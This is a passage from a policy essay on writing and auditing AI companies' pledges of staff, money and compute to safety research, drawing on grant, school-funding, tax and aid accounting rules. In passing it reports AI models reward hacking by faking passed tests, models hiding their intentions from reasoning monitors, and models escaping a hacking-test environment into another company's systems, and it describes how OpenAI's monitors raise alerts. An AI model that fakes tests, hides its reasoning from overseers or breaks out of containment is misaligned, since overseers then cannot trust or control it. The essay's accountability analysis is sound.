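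With approval, state and local governments can use random moment sampling, which means asking staff at random times what they are working on. They must draw the sample from all the employees whose pay is at issue and cover the whole period. An AI company could ask 100 researchers ten times each per quarter. If 30% of the 1,000 answers are "safety research", the true share of time is probably within about three percentage points of 30%. The margin is somewhat wider in practice, because one person's answers tend to be alike. The answers should go straight to the auditor so that managers can't pressure staff to give the answer they want.

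### Named people

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, stopped working in November 2023, six months before he resigned. Under eCFR's *§ 200.308 Revision of budget and program plans*, the recipient of a US government research grant needs the funder's written approval in advance if the project's leader will be away from the project for more than three months. The recipient also needs approval to cut the leader's time on the project by 25%, for example from 80% of a working week to 60%, or to replace anyone whom the grant identifies as key, by name or by position. The funder should normally reply within 30 days.

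A similar rule would have required OpenAI to ask for approval by about February 2024, when its pledge had more than three years left. By most accounts, the team's access to compute was getting worse by then, so the warning would have been timely.

A company that makes a pledge to the public has no funder to approve changes in staff. It could give that role to an independent board committee, or to outside evaluators like those Anthropic plans to admit. Nobody can force a researcher to stay, so the committee or evaluators would approve the replacement, checking that the successor has comparable experience and enough standing in the company to get the team what it needs. The pledge should apply this rule to only a handful of people, because applying it to everyone would make ordinary staff changes very slow.

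### Headcount when AI does part of the research

Headcount is becoming a worse guide to how much research a team can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 by November, which fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

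IT之家 reported that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. These figures come from Claude's own ratings of how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic sampled from internal records and sorted into categories.

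None of these figures can be converted into a number of researchers. OpenAI's 3.1 workdays are running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. For every eight hours a person worked, agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours, often several at once. Time an agent spends on a dead end also counts. OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

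The value of an agent's time depends heavily on the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. But in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recently published one. With thousands of dollars of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's gains.

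Agents also cost much less than researchers. At $18,000 for 800 hours, an agent costs $22.50 an hour, or $45,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. If the company in the first example could count agents as staff, it could fill the 70 missing posts for about $3.2 million a year. A pledge of staff should therefore count only people.

The safety team still needs agents, though, because everyone else has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the effect of AI on Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The first estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending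 on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and METR calls the second tentative. Still, a safety team without good agents could keep its share of the staff and fall further behind the other teams.

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers. If each safety researcher uses $600 of AI a day and each capability researcher uses $2,400, the safety team has 10% of the people but only 2.7% of the AI labour. The pledge should promise both groups the same AI budget per person. It should compare their median spending, because a few people use far more than the rest. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use the most AI each spend more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median at the time. A few such users could make a safety team's average look adequate while most of its members had very little.

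The company also has to decide whose budget pays for the agents. At $2,400 per researcher per day, 100 researchers use $60 million of AI at list price over a year of 250 working days. The company could take this out of the compute it promised to safety research while other teams get their agents free. Or it could announce the $60 million as a new pledge, although every researcher in the company gets the same amount of AI per person.

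### How $100 million becomes $45 million

Suppose a company announces that it will spend $100 million on safety research next year, including $60 million of compute.

| Item | Announced | New money at cost | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $60 million | $30 million | The company used the price it charges customers, which is twice its cost. |
| Overhead | $15 million | $0 | This is a share of rent, lawyers and accountants that the company would have paid for anyway. |
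| Staff | $25 million | $15 million | The budget already included $10 million of it before the announcement. |
| Total | $100 million | $45 million | |

The largest loss comes from a transfer price, the price at which one part of a company supplies another. Managers can choose this price because no market sets it. The company has a reasonable defence when chips are scarce, because if it could have sold the compute for $60 million, giving it to the safety team costs that much in lost sales. But it probably couldn't have sold all of it at list price, and most people who read about $100 million of spending will think of money leaving the company.

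US rules for government grants and contracts are stricter. If a grant recipient rents a building from a related organisation, it can generally charge the grant no more than owning the building would cost. Contractors usually have to value what one division supplies to another at cost, with an exception for some commercial products. An AI company can avoid the problem by promising compute in chip-hours and leaving compute out of any promise of money.

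Some overhead is a real cost of the research, since new staff need desks and someone to run the payroll. Grant recipients charge it as a percentage of direct costs, which are the costs that belong to one project. In 2024 the US government raised the standard rate from 10% to 15% for recipients that haven't negotiated their own. In the example, overhead is 18% of the announced direct costs, but 27% when the markup on compute is removed from those costs. A 15% rate on the $15 million of new staff spending would add $2.25 million to the $45 million.

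A company can count a large purchase toward its pledge all at once or spread it over several years. If it buys $30 million of equipment that will last five years, it can count $30 million in the first year or $6 million in each of the five. Either method is defensible, but a company that uses both will have counted $60 million by the end of the fifth year.

Cloud credits can cost a company much less than their face value. If a company gives outside researchers $10 million of credits, the researchers use half before the rest expire, and the service costs the company half its list price, the company has spent $2.5 million. Researchers also can't pay salaries with credits. Only the credits researchers use should count toward a pledge, valued at what they cost the company to provide.

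Pay in company stock can raise reported spending without adding anyone to the team. Fifty researchers who each receive $250,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock cost $25 million. If the stock price doubles and the company values the same number of shares at the new price, it can report $37.5 million for the same people. The pledge should require the company to value shares at their price on the day it grants them.

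The same money can also appear in several announcements. One university grant might count toward the pledges of a company, its charitable foundation and an industry fund to which both belong. A company can count chip-hours toward a compute pledge and then count their dollar value toward a funding pledge.

### Rules for which costs count

US grant rules allow a cost only if it is necessary for the project, reasonable in amount and properly documented, and if the recipient hasn't counted it toward its share of another federal project. Applying this last condition to AI companies would stop most double counting.

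A cost is allocable to a project to the extent that the project benefits from it. If a company builds a $20 million testing platform, and safety researchers account for 30% of its use and product teams for the rest, $6 million is allocable to safety research. The company needs usage records to show this. Without them, it could book all $20 million to safety because the platform once found a dangerous behaviour.

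The recipient must also treat similar costs alike. The usual example is administrative salaries, which Aprio's *10 Common Problems When Reporting Time and Effort on Federal Grants* explains normally belong in overhead. A recipient can charge an assistant's salary directly to a project only if the work is integral to that project, the assistant is identifiable with it, the budget includes the salary, and the recipient doesn't also recover the salary through overhead. Without these conditions, a recipient could count an assistant paid $150,000 once as safety staff and again in the overhead rate.

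An outsider can't tell from the safety budget alone whether a company divides costs consistently, because that depends on how it treats the same costs elsewhere. The company should therefore publish its rules for dividing costs before the pledge begins and have the auditor apply them to at least one capability team as well as to safety work.

A company can also move money between categories after the announcement. For larger grants, a US agency may restrict transfers between categories such as staff and supplies once the transfers add up to more than 10% of the total budget. Under the same limit, the company in the example could move up to $10 million, but it couldn't replace all $25 million of staff spending with compute at list price.

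### Money that adds to the budget

The $10 million that the company had already budgeted for staff is easy to find if someone kept a copy of the earlier budget. It's harder to identify money that the company would have added next year anyway. The US government has faced this problem for decades with Title I, a programme created in 1965 that gives money to school districts according to how many poor children they have. A district can accept the grant and spend less of its own money, so the children gain nothing.

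The Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Accountability Requirements That Apply to Title I-A* describes Title I's three rules against this. Under the "supplement, not supplant" rule, a district may use the grant only to add to the funds that state and local sources would otherwise provide (GovInfo, *§ 6321. Fiscal requirements*). The maintenance of effort rule requires a district to keep up its own spending. Under the comparability rule, schools that receive Title I money must get roughly the same state and local services as schools that don't.

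Applying the supplanting rule requires working out what a district would have done without the grant. Officials used to presume supplanting if the grant paid for something the law already required, something the district had paid for itself the year before, or something it provided to other students from its own funds. The same presumptions suit AI companies well. A company shouldn't be able to count toward its pledge model tests that a law already requires, posts it funded last year, or services it gives to every research team.

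In a 2019 announcement, the US Department of Education said the requirement had become "restrictive and burdensome" (Spaces4Learning, *Secretary DeVos*, 2019). Districts had an incentive to buy something separate and obviously extra, even when ordinary teaching needed the money more. An AI company under a similar requirement could fund a showy new project while leaving its existing safety team underfunded.

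Under a 2015 law that changed the test, a district now has to show that its method of distributing state and local money gives each Title I school everything it would get outside the programme. An AI company could likewise publish how it divides its ordinary research budget and show that the safety team gets its normal share before any pledged money arrives. The auditor would then check one formula instead of hundreds of purchases.

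Maintenance of effort involves less guesswork. A district must spend at least 90% of what it spent the year before, in total or per student. If it falls short, the state cuts its federal money in exact proportion, according to the South Dakota Department of Education. For example, a district that spent $50 million last year must spend at least $45 million this year. If it spends only $42.75 million, it is 5% short and loses 5% of the grant. The following year's comparison uses $45 million, so the district can't lower the standard by missing it. Since 2015, a district loses money only if it has also missed the standard at least once in the previous five years.

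### Whether the school rules worked

Gordon (2003), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, tested whether Title I money raised school spending. Simply comparing districts would be misleading, because those with larger grants also have more poor children and often less money of their own. Gordon instead looked at what happened when new census figures on child poverty, which the government used to set the grants, came out every ten years. A district's grant could jump when the figures were updated, even though poverty itself changes gradually. If local spending changed direction at that point, the grant was the likely cause.

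At first, state and local funding didn't change in response, so the grants added to school budgets. But within three years, local governments had substantially offset the changes in grants. Gordon's estimates are consistent with complete crowd-out, where an extra dollar of Title I money doesn't increase a district's total spending.

Cascio, Gordon and Reber (2013), in *Local Responses to Federal Grants*, studied the start of the programme in the American South and found a smaller offset. Each dollar of Title I money raised school spending by 50 cents in the average district. The increase was larger in districts that had less room to cut local taxes, which suggests that constraints on local governments reduced the offset.

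Neither study compares districts with and without the rules, so the rules may have prevented some crowd-out. But they were in force when the 1990 census changed the grants, and they evidently didn't prevent much of it. They require a district to maintain only 90% of its previous year's spending, which helps to explain why. A district that spends $50 million of its own money and receives an extra $2 million can offset the whole grant by cutting its own spending to $48 million, which is 96% of the previous year's level. If its spending would otherwise have grown to $52 million, it can offset the grant by keeping its spending at $50 million.

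An AI company can move resources much faster than a school district can change its taxes. When OpenAI restricted work with its Astra models in August 2026, the number of chips used for that work fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. That episode involved training runs rather than safety budgets, but it suggests that managers could offset a pledge within one quarter.

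A maintenance rule for an AI company should therefore allow much less slack than 10%, and it should apply for the whole pledge, because a check in the first year could miss changes by the third. The amount to be maintained also has to grow with the company. Suppose a company spends $50 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety, or 5%, and pledges another $50 million a year. Its research budget then triples to $3 billion. If it only has to maintain the original $50 million, it can keep the pledge by spending $100 million, which is 3.3% of the new budget. If it has to maintain 5%, it must spend $150 million plus the pledged $50 million, or $200 million in total.

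A company that expects to make a pledge could cut safety spending first to lower the baseline. Setting the baseline at the highest share in the previous eight quarters makes this pointless unless the company plans two years ahead.

### The starting point at Anthropic

Companies that sell shares in the United States must report their total research and development expense, but not how much of it goes to safety, so readers usually can't tell how much a new pledge adds.

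According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the November version of its prospectus, the company must, as a public benefit corporation, balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. These duties include no minimum budget for safety, so investors can't use them to work out what Anthropic will spend. After a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

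Anthropic has published an estimate, outside the prospectus, that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% in the same week.

If research took 60% to 70% of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and the 6% share from the week in July was typical, safety research used roughly $200 million to $235 million of compute a quarter. A new pledge of $100 million would equal about six weeks of existing safety compute. The estimate leaves out salaries and could be well off, since it extrapolates from one week to three months.

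Better figures may become available, since Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators monitor metrics such as the share of compute for safety. METR's study shows that outsiders can already get access to staffing data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the foreword to its public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) promises "an honest accounting of our work" every year. A table of safety staff, payroll and other spending would fit well there, and it would be hard to argue that a yearly total helps competitors much.

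### Recommended wording

These clauses cover staff and money. Compute has its own clauses, so none of it counts here. The numbers are examples.

1. In every quarter, the Company will employ at least 100 more full-time equivalents in safety research than it did on average over the four quarters before this pledge. It counts people on its payroll, averaged over every pay period. Vacancies and AI agents do not count.
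2. For everyone it counts, the Company keeps records of all the work it pays that person for, adding up to 100%. Each quarter, it corrects planned figures to match the work done.
3. The average pay grade in safety research may not be lower than in capability research.
4. The Company needs written approval from the independent reviewer before it replaces the head of the safety team or any of the four research leads. It also needs approval if one of them will be away for more than three months or will cut the time spent on safety research by 25% or more.
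5. If a post stays empty for more than six months, the Company gives the unspent salary to outside safety researchers as grants.
6. The median safety researcher gets at least as large a budget for AI agents as the median capability researcher. This budget does not come out of the compute promised to safety research.
7. The Company will spend $50 million a year on safety research in addition to the amount in clause 8. It counts salaries, grants and purchases at cost, and overhead of up to 15% of salaries. It values stock on the day it grants it, spreads equipment evenly over its useful life and counts each dollar toward only one pledge.
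8. Before it counts any spending toward clause 7, the Company spends on safety research at least the same share of its research budget, excluding compute, as in the highest of the eight quarters before this pledge.
9. Transfers between salaries, grants and purchases may not exceed 10% of the year's amount without the consent of the head of the safety team.
10. The Company publishes its rules for dividing costs and the starting figures for clauses 1 and 8 on the day it makes this pledge. Every year, it publishes full-time equivalents by pay grade, payroll, and spending in each category.

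## Deciding what work counts as safety research

A company can carefully specify the chips, staff and money it pledges and still give most of them to other work if it gets to decide what "safety research" means. This makes the purpose clause the biggest loophole in a typical pledge. Researchers notice when they get old chips or wait days for a job to start, but a company that counts its existing work as safety research takes nothing away from anyone who would complain.

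AI companies use "safety" for at least four kinds of work. Product moderation stops a chatbot from helping its users do harm. Security prevents theft of a model's weights and, increasingly, keeps the model from breaking into other people's systems. Monitoring checks what models do while they run. Long-term alignment research looks for ways to make future, more capable models do what people intend. A company that sells AI has to pay for moderation, security and monitoring anyway. Long-term research is the easiest to postpone, so people who ask for a pledge usually have that research in mind.

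A single experiment can also make a model both safer and more capable. In reward hacking, for example, a model learns to score well in training without doing the task, perhaps by writing code that fakes a passed test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts reducing such behaviour as alignment work. A model that stops faking tests is more honest, but it is also a better programmer, which customers will pay for. InstructGPT (2022) is another example. OpenAI trained it on human ratings of its answers, a method that alignment researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI then used the same method in building ChatGPT.

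These are not rare exceptions. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work.

### The same jobs at 6%, 11% or 33%

Larsen and Dean's example company uses 68 units of compute for research, 64 of them for capability research. It uses another 4 for safeguard classifiers, programs that check for misuse. Suppose a quarter of the capability research, or 16 units, also makes models somewhat safer.

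| What the company counts as safety | Calculation | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Research that does almost nothing for capability | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| That research and the safeguard classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |
| Both of these and the mixed research | 24 / 72 | 33.3% |

The company runs the same jobs in every row. Under the broadest definition, it could pledge a third of its research compute to safety and keep the pledge without changing anything.

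### Anthropic's 6%

The best available figure for a leading company is Anthropic's estimate that safety research uses about 6% of its research compute. The estimate was disclosed on September 17, 2026, and covers July 13 to July 20.

Anthropic used a strict definition, close to the one in the first row of the table. According to IT之家, Anthropic excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. Both exclusions lower the estimate, which is why Anthropic calls it conservative. Readers would need to know how much compute each exclusion covers to compare the estimate with another company's.

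Anthropic's best-effort labels are probably more accurate than labels a company would produce under a pledge, because no target depended on them in July. Once a company has pledged 20% to safety research, every manager with a borderline project has a reason to call it safety research.

The base excludes compute that serves customers, and safety research's share of it can be unusual in any single week. Suppose safety research uses 6 of 100 units, and a training run that uses 40 units ends. Until other research uses those chips, the same safety work is 6 of 60 units, so its share rises from 6% to 10%.

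The disclosure includes a second figure, 12%, which news outlets have read in two ways. IT之家 took it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that goes to safety. EconoTimes took it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research, in which case it doesn't measure safety research at all. If IT之家 is right, safety's overall share could rise as AI takes over more research, without anyone deciding to raise it. A company can prevent this confusion by stating both the numerator and the denominator.

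*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An inspector can confirm the hours used, for example that a job retrained a model on 500 chips for two days, but the same job could be a study of honesty or an attempt to build a better product. Anthropic also discussed reserving resources for safety work, according to EconoTimes. If it does, the strict definition it used in July would be a good starting point for deciding what work counts.

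### OpenAI's 20% is a running cost

The 20% figure that OpenAI gave for monitoring in August 2026 is a percentage of only the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot between kinds of work, so it is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%.

The monitoring covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also covers all other use of the stronger Astra models with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

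The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference were 15% of the total, monitoring would use 0.20 × 15% = 3% of OpenAI's total compute. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers. Much of that research is the training that OpenAI is monitoring, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean that OpenAI spends the money on safety research.

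Monitoring compute is an operating cost because it rises and falls with the work being monitored. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks that summer. The paused runs needed no monitoring, but a safety experiment could have used the idle chips. If OpenAI doubled its training, monitoring would use about twice as much compute, and a pledge that counted this as safety research would reward the company for training more.

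Counting spending on monitoring would also penalise good research. If the safety team found a way to monitor equally well at half the cost, the company's reported contribution to safety would fall.

Research on monitoring should still count. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found last year that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses some misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions. The experiments that showed this were safety research. Running the finished monitor every day, however, is part of the cost of operating a dangerous model, as smoke alarms are for a chemical plant.

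### What happens when a label is worth money

Governments have long experience with rewards that depend on how spending is classified. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a programme that cut the profit tax from 25% to 15% for companies that qualified as high-tech firms. One condition was that a firm spend at least 6% of its sales on research if it was small, 4% if it was medium-sized and 3% if it was large.

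For example, a medium-sized firm with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million needs to spend 4 million yuan on research to qualify. If it spends only 3.5 million, it can relabel half a million of office costs as research and save a million yuan in tax.

In tax records, the economists found far more firms reporting research spending just above a threshold than would normally be there. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, and these firms' other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point. A real increase in research would not obviously explain that drop. The economists then built a model of firms' choices and estimated that relabelling other expenses as research accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

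If an AI company that reported giving 20% of its compute to safety relabelled at the same rate, the true share would be about 15%. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese firms stood to gain a tax cut and risked an inspection, while an AI company usually risks only its reputation. The programme still increased real research, and according to the study's model, a threshold works better than a tax credit for every yuan spent when relabelling is common. Outsiders can apply the economists' test to AI companies. If a company's safety research rises by five points in the same quarter that its product moderation falls by five, it has probably relabelled moderation as safety research.

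Donors can count some spending at home as foreign aid without breaking any rule. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets the definition of aid, lets them include some of the cost of supporting refugees in the donor country for the first 12 months. In 2024, its members counted $27.8 billion this way, 13.1% of their $212.1 billion in aid, according to preliminary OECD figures. Refugees need the help, but most people who hear about a country's aid budget imagine money going abroad. Britain, which was aiming to give about 0.5% of its national income in aid, spent about 29% of its aid on refugees at home in 2022, and much of that money came out of programmes abroad.

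The OECD publishes refugee costs on a separate line, so anyone can subtract them from total aid and get $184.3 billion. AI companies should likewise list spending on moderation, security and monitoring separately, so that readers who disagree with a company's definition of safety research can apply their own.

### A written list

The simplest solution is to write down what counts and what doesn't. It works best when the list draws the line between neighbouring activities.

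| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Testing whether models deceive people, hide their abilities or resist correction | Tests that a law or the company's own release process requires |
| Studying a model's internal activity to explain harmful behaviour | Using the same tools to make a model faster or more accurate |
| Designing and testing new ways to monitor or contain models | Running monitors, classifiers and content filters |
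| Training research copies of a model to find out what makes models honest | Training the version that customers will use |

Researchers can check a project against such a list before they start, outsiders can read it, and using it takes almost no effort. Companies also wouldn't have to do much more than they already do. When OpenAI tightened security in August, it moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first, so it evidently has some way of telling which jobs those are.

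The hard part is wording the list so that companies can't get around it. Westover and Sheffield also want their definition of capability work to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. They would rather call harmless work "capability" than miss real capability work. Larsen and Dean similarly count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also has safety benefits. For a pledge, this means doubtful work doesn't count as safety research. Westover and Sheffield also largely ignore activities that use little compute, which would save a company from arguing about hundreds of small jobs.

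However, neither pair of researchers thinks the line is sharp. Larsen and Dean write that a crisp definition is hard to give, and Westover and Sheffield suggest that dropping the exemption for safety work might make their definition easier to apply. Larsen and Dean would therefore have the company publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute were mislabelled, the chance of at least one mislabelled project in the sample would be

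1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%,

although a reader would still have to recognise it from the description.

A strict list can also push researchers away from useful work. The study of reward hacking might do more for safety than anything else the team could run, but it wouldn't count if it also made the model a better programmer. Lists go out of date, too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking skills when they escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone writing a list in 2023 could easily have left out research on containing such models.

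### An independent panel

A panel of outside experts can deal with projects that a list would misclassify. It can ask what a project is for, look at the experimental design and take account of new kinds of research. It can also count part of a project. If the panel thinks a company would have paid for half of the reward hacking study just to improve its product, it can count only the other half.

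The AI Futures Project considers a version of this competitive with its preferred rule. Auditors would check that the company used the compute for safety research and estimate how much it would gain by building any capability insights into its best models. The required share of compute would then depend on those gains. Asking how much the company would gain is better than asking whether a project is "really" safety research, because the gains can be small, medium or large.

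But the panel would have to make that estimate with much less information than the company has. A research team can describe almost any project in terms of safety, and only people who know the company's other plans can tell how the company will use the results. Most experts who understand frontier research work for an AI company, used to work for one or hope to. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure outside risk assessors, and companies would have the same reason to pressure a panel.

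A company can limit these problems by sending the panel only its largest disputed projects and by publishing the decisions, so that similar projects get similar treatment. It should also set a deadline for each decision. If a panel takes three months to approve a two-week experiment, researchers will stick to projects that clearly qualify.

### Publishing the work instead of defining it

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule, which it credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, largely avoids defining safety research. Under this rule, a company may use the pledged compute for anything as long as it publishes the code and results. It may also give the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

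The rule removes the reward for cheating. Suppose a capability experiment needs $10 million of compute and would give the company a $30 million advantage if its competitors didn't know about it.

| Where the company runs the experiment | What it gains |
|---|---|
| On its own compute, in secret | $30 million − $10 million = $20 million |
| On pledged compute, disguised as safety research and kept secret | $30 million, since it owes the compute anyway |
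| On pledged compute, with code and results published | Whatever a short head start is worth, perhaps $3 million |

If a company doesn't have to publish the results, it gains most by disguising an experiment as safety research. A publication requirement changes this, because the company then does better to pay for the experiment from its own budget and keep the results private. An inspector only needs to check that the company published what it ran with the pledged resources, and doesn't have to judge the researchers' intentions.

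Requiring publication may make the research less relevant. The most useful safety experiments often involve the company's newest model and the code that trains it. If the researchers had to publish all of that, the company would probably keep them away from it, and they would study an older or simpler model instead. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and suggests a compromise in which the company publishes all results, and all code except types that the auditors have approved for redaction in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers can ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capability progress is still made public.

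The AI Futures Project would apply this rule to its proposed minimum share, which would start near 5% and perhaps rise to 25%. In its forecasts, it assumes that the 25% would still speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research, or about a fifth of the safety share.

The rule has other gaps. A company might publish its training code but keep the trained model and sell it, so "results" has to include any weights and data the company wants to use elsewhere. A one-year deadline would leave the company most of its advantage in such a fast-moving field. Some safety results, such as working instructions for getting a model to help make a weapon, would be dangerous to publish. Published capability research also helps every competitor, including careless and foreign ones. The AI Futures Project is more comfortable with publishing a company's algorithmic secrets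 under an international agreement than when the United States acts alone.

Publication also doesn't make work useful for safety. A company could spend the pledged compute on a harmless weather model and publish everything. One that already releases its models and code for free could count an entire training run it had planned anyway toward the pledge. A pledge that uses the publication rule still needs to require a safety purpose, though it can be a broad one.

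Finally, people have to be able to find the work. A commenter pointed out that *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* probably undercounted Anthropic's safety posts, because many appear only on a separate alignment blog. A single public register of safety work would solve this.

### Three projects under each rule

Suppose a company says it gave 200,000 chip-hours to safety research last quarter, across three projects. It used 60,000 to train a coding model to stop faking test results, which also made the model complete more tasks. It used 100,000 to monitor its own AI agents and 40,000 to search for signs of hidden goals inside an unreleased model.

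| Project | Written list | Independent panel | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a coding model from faking tests (60,000) | 0, because the work also improves capability | 30,000, if the panel attributes half to product development | 60,000, if the company publishes the method and the gain in coding |
| Monitoring the company's agents (100,000) | 0, because this is a running cost | 0, for the same reason | 0, because the company won't publish its agents' work |
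| Searching for hidden goals (40,000) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000, with the architecture redacted |
| Total | 40,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

None of the rules counts more than half of what the company claimed. They differ mainly on the coding project. The publication rule is the most sensible there because it leaves the choice to the company. If the company would gain more by keeping the better coding method secret, it can do so and devote another 60,000 chip-hours to safety.

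The three rules also work well together. The list can settle the clear cases, publication can settle the mixed ones, and a panel can decide the few large projects still in dispute. A company that wants only one rule should choose the strict list, which is the cheapest to run and errs in the right direction, by counting too little work rather than too much.

### Recommended wording

These clauses define safety research for all the others. The numbers are examples.

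1. Safety research is work that mainly aims to find out how AI models could cause serious harm, or to make such harm less likely. Work counts if it has this aim and fits the "counts" column of the attached list.
2. Moderation, security operations, the running of monitors and classifiers, and tests that a law or the Company's release process requires do not count. The Company reports the compute for each of them separately.
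3. Work that has the aim in clause 1 but also makes models more able counts only if the Company publishes the code and results, including any gain in capability, within 60 days of finishing it. The Company may not use weights, data or methods from this work in its other models until it has published them.
4. The Company may redact code that would reveal a model's architecture and details that would help someone cause serious harm. The independent reviewer must approve any other redaction in advance. No redaction may hide a gain in capability.
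5. A panel of five outside experts decides disputes about any project that uses more than 1% of a quarter's safety compute. Its members may not have worked for the Company or held its stock in the past three years. The panel decides within ten working days, may count part of a project and publishes its reasons. Disputed work does not count until the panel approves it.
6. The panel reviews the list once a year. Changes apply only to projects that start afterwards.
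7. The Company keeps one public register of everything it publishes under this pledge. Each quarter, it adds descriptions of 30 projects that it counted as safety research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

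## Checking whether the pledge was kept

The clauses on chips, staff and purpose depend on figures the company compiles about itself. Someone outside the company has to check those figures, starting from records that managers can't easily adjust.

### Verified compute disclosure

Verified compute disclosure, the system of audited reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in November 2026, would provide a check on whether the pledge was kept. Lifland (2026) made the case for it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* and suggested government support for the auditors. Larsen and Dean set out the steps a week later. They want to slow AI development by capping capability research, so their auditors would look mainly for hidden capability work. A resource pledge sets a minimum for safety research, but checking it requires the same records.

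Lifland divides the check into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used for what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the published result with two sample disclosures, from before and after a company cuts back its capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
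| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A reader couldn't tell from either disclosure whether the company had kept a pledge to safety research. Westover and Sheffield define "other research" as work that barely improves capabilities, which can include narrow kinds of product development. A company with a pledge should add a line for safety research alone.

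### A complete log

The check starts with a database that has an entry for every job on the company's chips. In Larsen and Dean's design, each entry holds the chip type, the chip-hours and the time the job ran. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
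| Customers' use of models | Account, model, amount of text, and whether the text later feeds into training |
| The company's own use of models | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the work it monitors |

The log also keeps transcripts, except where the company has agreed to retain no data.

The links between entries matter because AI agents now start many of the jobs. If a researcher asks an agent to study dishonesty and the agent launches 300 training runs, the auditor can use the links to trace all 300 back to that request. The auditor can also follow the links forward to see, for example, whether a job labelled as safety research produced data that the company then used to train its next product.

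Some false entries are obviously implausible. Customer jobs in the sample log process roughly 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chip-hour, so 41 million tokens take about 310 chip-hours. If an entry listed 3,100 chip-hours for the same text, the auditor would ask what the remaining chip-hours were used for.

The company should record the label when a researcher submits the job, and keep the old label visible if anyone changes it. Then the auditor can easily find a burst of relabelling in the last week of a quarter.

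### Matching the log to the chips

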